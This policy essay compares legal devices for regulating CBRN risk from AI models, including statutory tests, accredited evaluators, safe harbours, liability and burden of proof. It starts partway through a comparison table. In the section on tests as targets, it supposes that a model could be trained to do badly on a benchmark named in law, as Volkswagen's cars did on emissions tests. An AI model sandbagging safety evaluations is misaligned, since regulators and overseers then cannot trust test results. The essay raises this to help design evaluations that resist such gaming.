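| Presumption of compliance | Standards body | Revised standard | The EU's future harmonised standard |
| Accredited evaluators | Evaluator, within its licence | Evaluator's decision | Verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act |
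| Protection for testers | Outside researcher | At any time | The EU code's ban on suing evaluators |
| Liability for harm | Developer, and later a court | Case by case | Ordinary negligence law |

### A test in the statute, or an agency that picks one

A legislature can write both the test and the result that triggers the duty into the statute. Everyone then knows which test counts, and officials have little room to favour one company. The United States did something close to this in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which bans any food additive that appropriate tests show to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause sets no minimum dose, so as chemists learned to detect smaller traces, it began to cover risks that regulators considered negligible. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because of tumours in rats, and Congress had to pass a law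 to keep it on sale. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause.

An AI benchmark would probably go out of date much faster, as WMDP did, and only another statute could replace it.

The legislature can instead set the goal, leave the choice of test to an agency and set a date for the agency to review that choice. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common air pollutants and must review them every five years. But agencies miss deadlines. The EPA kept its 1978 limit for lead in the air for 30 years, then made it ten times stricter after a lawsuit. The White House science office also missed its 2025 deadline for new DNA screening rules. A statute can reduce this problem by specifying what happens if the agency is late, such as a stricter default taking effect.

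Companies may also object to the agency's power. In the summer of 2026, California's SB 813 still proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the standards had to go through the usual rule-making process, with public comment and court review. The legislature dropped the commission and gave a narrower task to a state agency with working groups. The Chamber's concern about expertise is valid for CBRN, since few people can judge both a virology test and a radiological one, but an agency can appoint a separate panel for each.

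### Presumed compliance

Under EU product law, toys that follow the European toy safety standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A toy maker can use another method, but then has to show that the method is good enough. The presumption saves companies a lot of argument, and specialists can revise the standard without a new law.

The device fails when a product meets the standard but is dangerous in a way the standard's writers didn't consider. If a standard for AI models treated CBRN as a single risk, as the EU code does, a developer might claim compliance for a model that nobody had seriously tested for radiological misuse.

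People disagree most about what a company should get for complying. The first draft of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body some protection in court. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed this as a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes a safe harbour (protection from liability) for developers that submit their models to biological testing and address the risks it reveals. This is easier to defend than protection for merely holding a certificate, though someone still has to judge whether the developer did enough. SecureBio builds such tests, so it would gain work from the arrangement.

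Anthropic takes the opposite view, although it would benefit from a safe harbour. Its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* says that complying with a federal law should not by itself give a developer immunity, or even a presumption in its favour, under state liability law (Anthropic, 2026).

### Accredited evaluators and who pays them

Under accreditation, the government decides who may test and leaves much of the method to the testers. In the EU, for example, governments designate private "notified bodies", which medical device manufacturers pay to certify their products.

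A licence needs to specify what the evaluator must examine first-hand, because an AI auditor who checks only a company's documents could miss a bad CBRN test. A similar failure occurred in medical devices, where the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices themselves.

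The other problem is that evaluators know a harsh report could lose them next year's contract, even if their fee can't depend on the result, as under California's SB 813. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Its framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, and they could be required to wait before taking a job with a developer.

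Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution control. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned environmental auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. Other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than conventional ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A CBRN evaluation would be harder to repeat than a smokestack measurement, and random assignment would achieve little if only two or three organisations were qualified.

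Industry groups in California have cited the shortage of evaluators to argue against compulsory audits. In a letter quoted in the committee analysis, they called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said there were no proper standards for audits. By July 2026, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in the state, and the annual audit in an early version of SB 53 had been dropped. The groups were right about the shortage, but few people will start an auditing firm without customers, and Illinois's 2028 requirement gives them a reason to start now.

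Anthropic's framework also describes a way to use evaluators when their results are inconclusive. If the evaluation was missing, or the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, an agency could fine the developer or forbid further releases until the developer corrected the problem. The agency would not have to prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, a question current tests can rarely settle.

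### Protection for people who test

An outside researcher who asks a chatbot dangerous questions to see whether it answers may lose their account or face a lawsuit for breaking the company's terms. A legal safe harbour would protect such researchers if they acted in good faith, for example by reporting their findings to the developer and keeping hazardous answers private.

Computer security offers a precedent for legally protecting AI safety research. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking statute. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI safety researchers lack similar encouragement and protection, and wants Congress to create a safe harbour for research on generative AI. NTIA, a US agency, collected public comments on AI accountability. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* reports support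 for protecting researchers and perhaps some auditors. Some commenters doubted that developers should get similar protection for harm connected with their systems.

In CBRN testing, good faith is hard to verify because a tester and an attacker may send a model the same prompts, and both may say they are doing research. A developer that has to tolerate anyone who claims to be a tester will find it harder to block attackers. Registering testers in advance would help, though it would exclude some capable amateurs. Legal protection for testers would also have to cover weapons and secrecy law, since a developer's promise not to sue is of little use to someone accused of creating Restricted Data. Even with that protection, an outsider could test a version of the model that has no safeguards only if the developer provided it.

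### Liability, with tests as evidence of care

Liability works after the harm. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the injury. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge:

B < P × L

B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. A careful person takes a precaution that costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Spending that much to guard against a possible loss of $1 billion would be reasonable if the trial led to safeguards that lowered the probability of the loss by more than 0.19 percentage points. A developer that tested thoroughly and acted on the results would have good evidence of care, while one that skipped a test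 its competitors ran would have to justify that decision.

Nuclear power is a useful precedent because one accident could cost more than any operator can pay. Since 1957, US law has required operators to have financial cover for accidents and has limited their total liability. Operators must now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on this system and on rules for aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose better safety documentation for AI. They point out that establishing who is liable is hard when companies keep their testing procedures secret.

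Liability for AI has the same weakness, because a developer can risk far more damage than it could pay for. A developer with $10 billion in assets that risks causing $1 trillion in damage can lose only 1% of what its victims would lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Victims of a biological attack might also be unable to show that a chatbot helped the attacker.

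Liability can also discourage testing. The 2025 essay *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes legal advice that warns companies about putting known dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A developer that never runs a virology test has no alarming result that could be used against it. The essay proposes making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers.

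A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. It provides for class actions, gives victims six years from discovering an injury to sue, and voids contracts that shift the cost to someone else. Careful testing would no longer be a defence against such a claim, but it would still be worth doing if it prevented the harm. By contrast, the analyst Dean Ball has proposed a safe harbour that, according to *Liability for misuse of models*, would cover misuse by customers but leave developers liable if they lost control of a model. It would therefore protect a developer whose customer used a chatbot to plan a chemical attack.

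### Who bears the uncertainty

Whichever device a legislature uses, it has to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. For example, if a duty applied to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success, a trial with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, like Active Site's for a typical laboratory task, would not settle whether the duty applied.

The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If the law requires proof of danger, the duty applies only when the whole interval is above 2, so the developer has no duty. If the law instead requires the developer to rule out the danger, the duty applies unless the whole interval is below 2, so the developer has the duty. Choosing between these rules is a political decision about who should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

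A legislature could also work with probabilities. The best estimate from the trial was 1.42. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard error is:

(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.322

Twofold uplift then lies this many standard errors above the best estimate:

(ln 2 − ln 1.42) ÷ 0.322 ≈ 1.06

That leaves a probability of about 14% that the true uplift was twofold or more. Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous model without the duty, and D the cost of imposing the duty on a model that didn't need it. Imposing the duty is worthwhile if:

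0.14 × M > 0.86 × D

This is true if M is more than about six times D. Someone who worries mainly about pandemics will think M is obviously larger than that, but someone who worries about delaying useful medical research may disagree. A bigger trial wouldn't settle their disagreement about how M compares with D.

American law has put the burden of proof on companies in some cases and on regulators in others. Since 1962, a company has had to show that a new drug is both safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law mostly left the EPA to show that a substance posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and a court overturned most of the ban in 1991.

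The rule also affects how well developers test. A small, imprecise trial suits the developer if the government has the burden of proof, but a developer that has to rule out twofold uplift has a reason to pay for precision. Assuming the estimate stayed at 1.42, the whole interval would fall below 2 with roughly 520 participants instead of 153, or about 3.4 times as many. At the same cost per person, that trial would cost about $6.5 million.

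In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favour putting the burden on developers and setting thresholds with a margin of safety. They warn against treating every statistically significant increase as intolerable, because that would punish developers who look carefully for small effects. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

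To stop a model under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was foreseeable and near-term, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would be unlikely to persuade a judge with an interval like Active Site's.

### Demands for more evidence

Some people think legislators should wait for clearer results. The investor Martin Casado wants new AI rules only once researchers understand the marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to existing computer systems. Governor Newsom similarly demanded empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

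*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues, however, that this can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Companies disclose results selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on catastrophes that have never happened. The essay distinguishes substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. Uncertainty may justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce information. The essay lists 15 process measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

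The essay also compares calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and complains that five of the 17 people who wrote one such call had undisclosed business interests. Readers should know about those interests, but they don't make the argument wrong. The group, led by Rishi Bommasani, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

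The distinction between process and substance is harder to maintain for CBRN. Registering a model costs a developer very little, but an independent assessment of biological risk may cost millions of dollars and produce records that would interest an attacker. Legislators still need to decide which process rules are worth the expense and the security risk.

### Tests as targets and hidden policy choices

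In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. A developer could similarly train a model to do badly on a benchmark named in law. Gupta and Reddie describe this as a familiar failure of regulation based on numerical measures, because a measure becomes less reliable when companies aim for it.

One proposal is to use "live" benchmarks that change as models and attackers do. Regulators can also keep questions secret, use several kinds of test and check models again after release. These steps make cheating harder but also make results harder to compare over time.

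Gupta and Reddie also worry that a technical threshold can conceal a policy decision. A figure such as 10²⁵ operations determines which companies have to pay for compliance and which dangerous systems escape scrutiny, even though it looks neutral. Companies that control access to the models can also influence what evidence exists. A legislature can avoid some of this by deciding openly how much risk it will accept and asking specialists only how to measure it. In the example above, elected politicians would choose the twofold limit and the burden of proof, and scientists would design the trial.

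### Models that people have already downloaded

The most serious objection to all six devices is that once a developer has released a model's weights openly, neither a test nor a legal duty on the developer can recall them. The best reply answers this objection only in part.

A law can require an open model to be tested before its weights become public. Raman and colleagues say the testers should be able to retrain the model to see what a user could add or remove. They also warn against judging each open model only by comparison with the last one. If each release could add 20% to the uplift from its predecessor, five releases would multiply uplift by about 2.5, even though each increase looked acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline year.

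Badly designed penalties can make the problem worse. In a written statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold points out that if a law punishes developers when someone steals their weights but lets them publish the weights freely, they can avoid the penalty by publishing. He suggests combining strict liability with a safe harbour that developers can apply for, or limiting the liability to the largest developers.

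Once a dangerous model is public, or if a developer abroad ignores the law, governments have to rely on other defences. Half of Anthropic's framework deals with these, on the grounds that they work "wherever the capability originates". They include disease surveillance, stockpiles and the capacity to respond to attacks, all of which take years to build. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar combination of prevention, detection, response and recovery, because AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving more people abilities that once belonged to state programmes. Testing a public model is still useful because health agencies can use the results to decide which threats to prepare for first.

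### Legislating first or measuring first

Those who want legislation first mostly distrust voluntary testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They argue that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) adds that voluntary standards penalise responsible companies, which pay for safety while others do not.

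Waiting may also make measurement harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand.

In March 2024, Anthropic argued for measuring before legislating, because a premature law could fix bad tests in place. It expected third-party testing to become compulsory eventually, but wanted companies, governments and researchers to try out a system first, since nobody yet knew which standards would work. By June 2026 it had changed its position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers.

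Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its position. The proposed thresholds weaken that charge because they cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Smaller competitors would be exempt, although a fast-growing one would face the full cost of compliance when it crossed the thresholds.

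SecureBio's position lies between the two. It wants to standardise biological tests and improve evaluators' access before a crisis, but leaves open who should have the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. It would first require an independent biological evaluation of any model that the federal government buys or uses. This requirement could begin without a general law on AI releases, but a developer with no government customers could ignore it, just as a privately funded laboratory can ignore NSTM-6.
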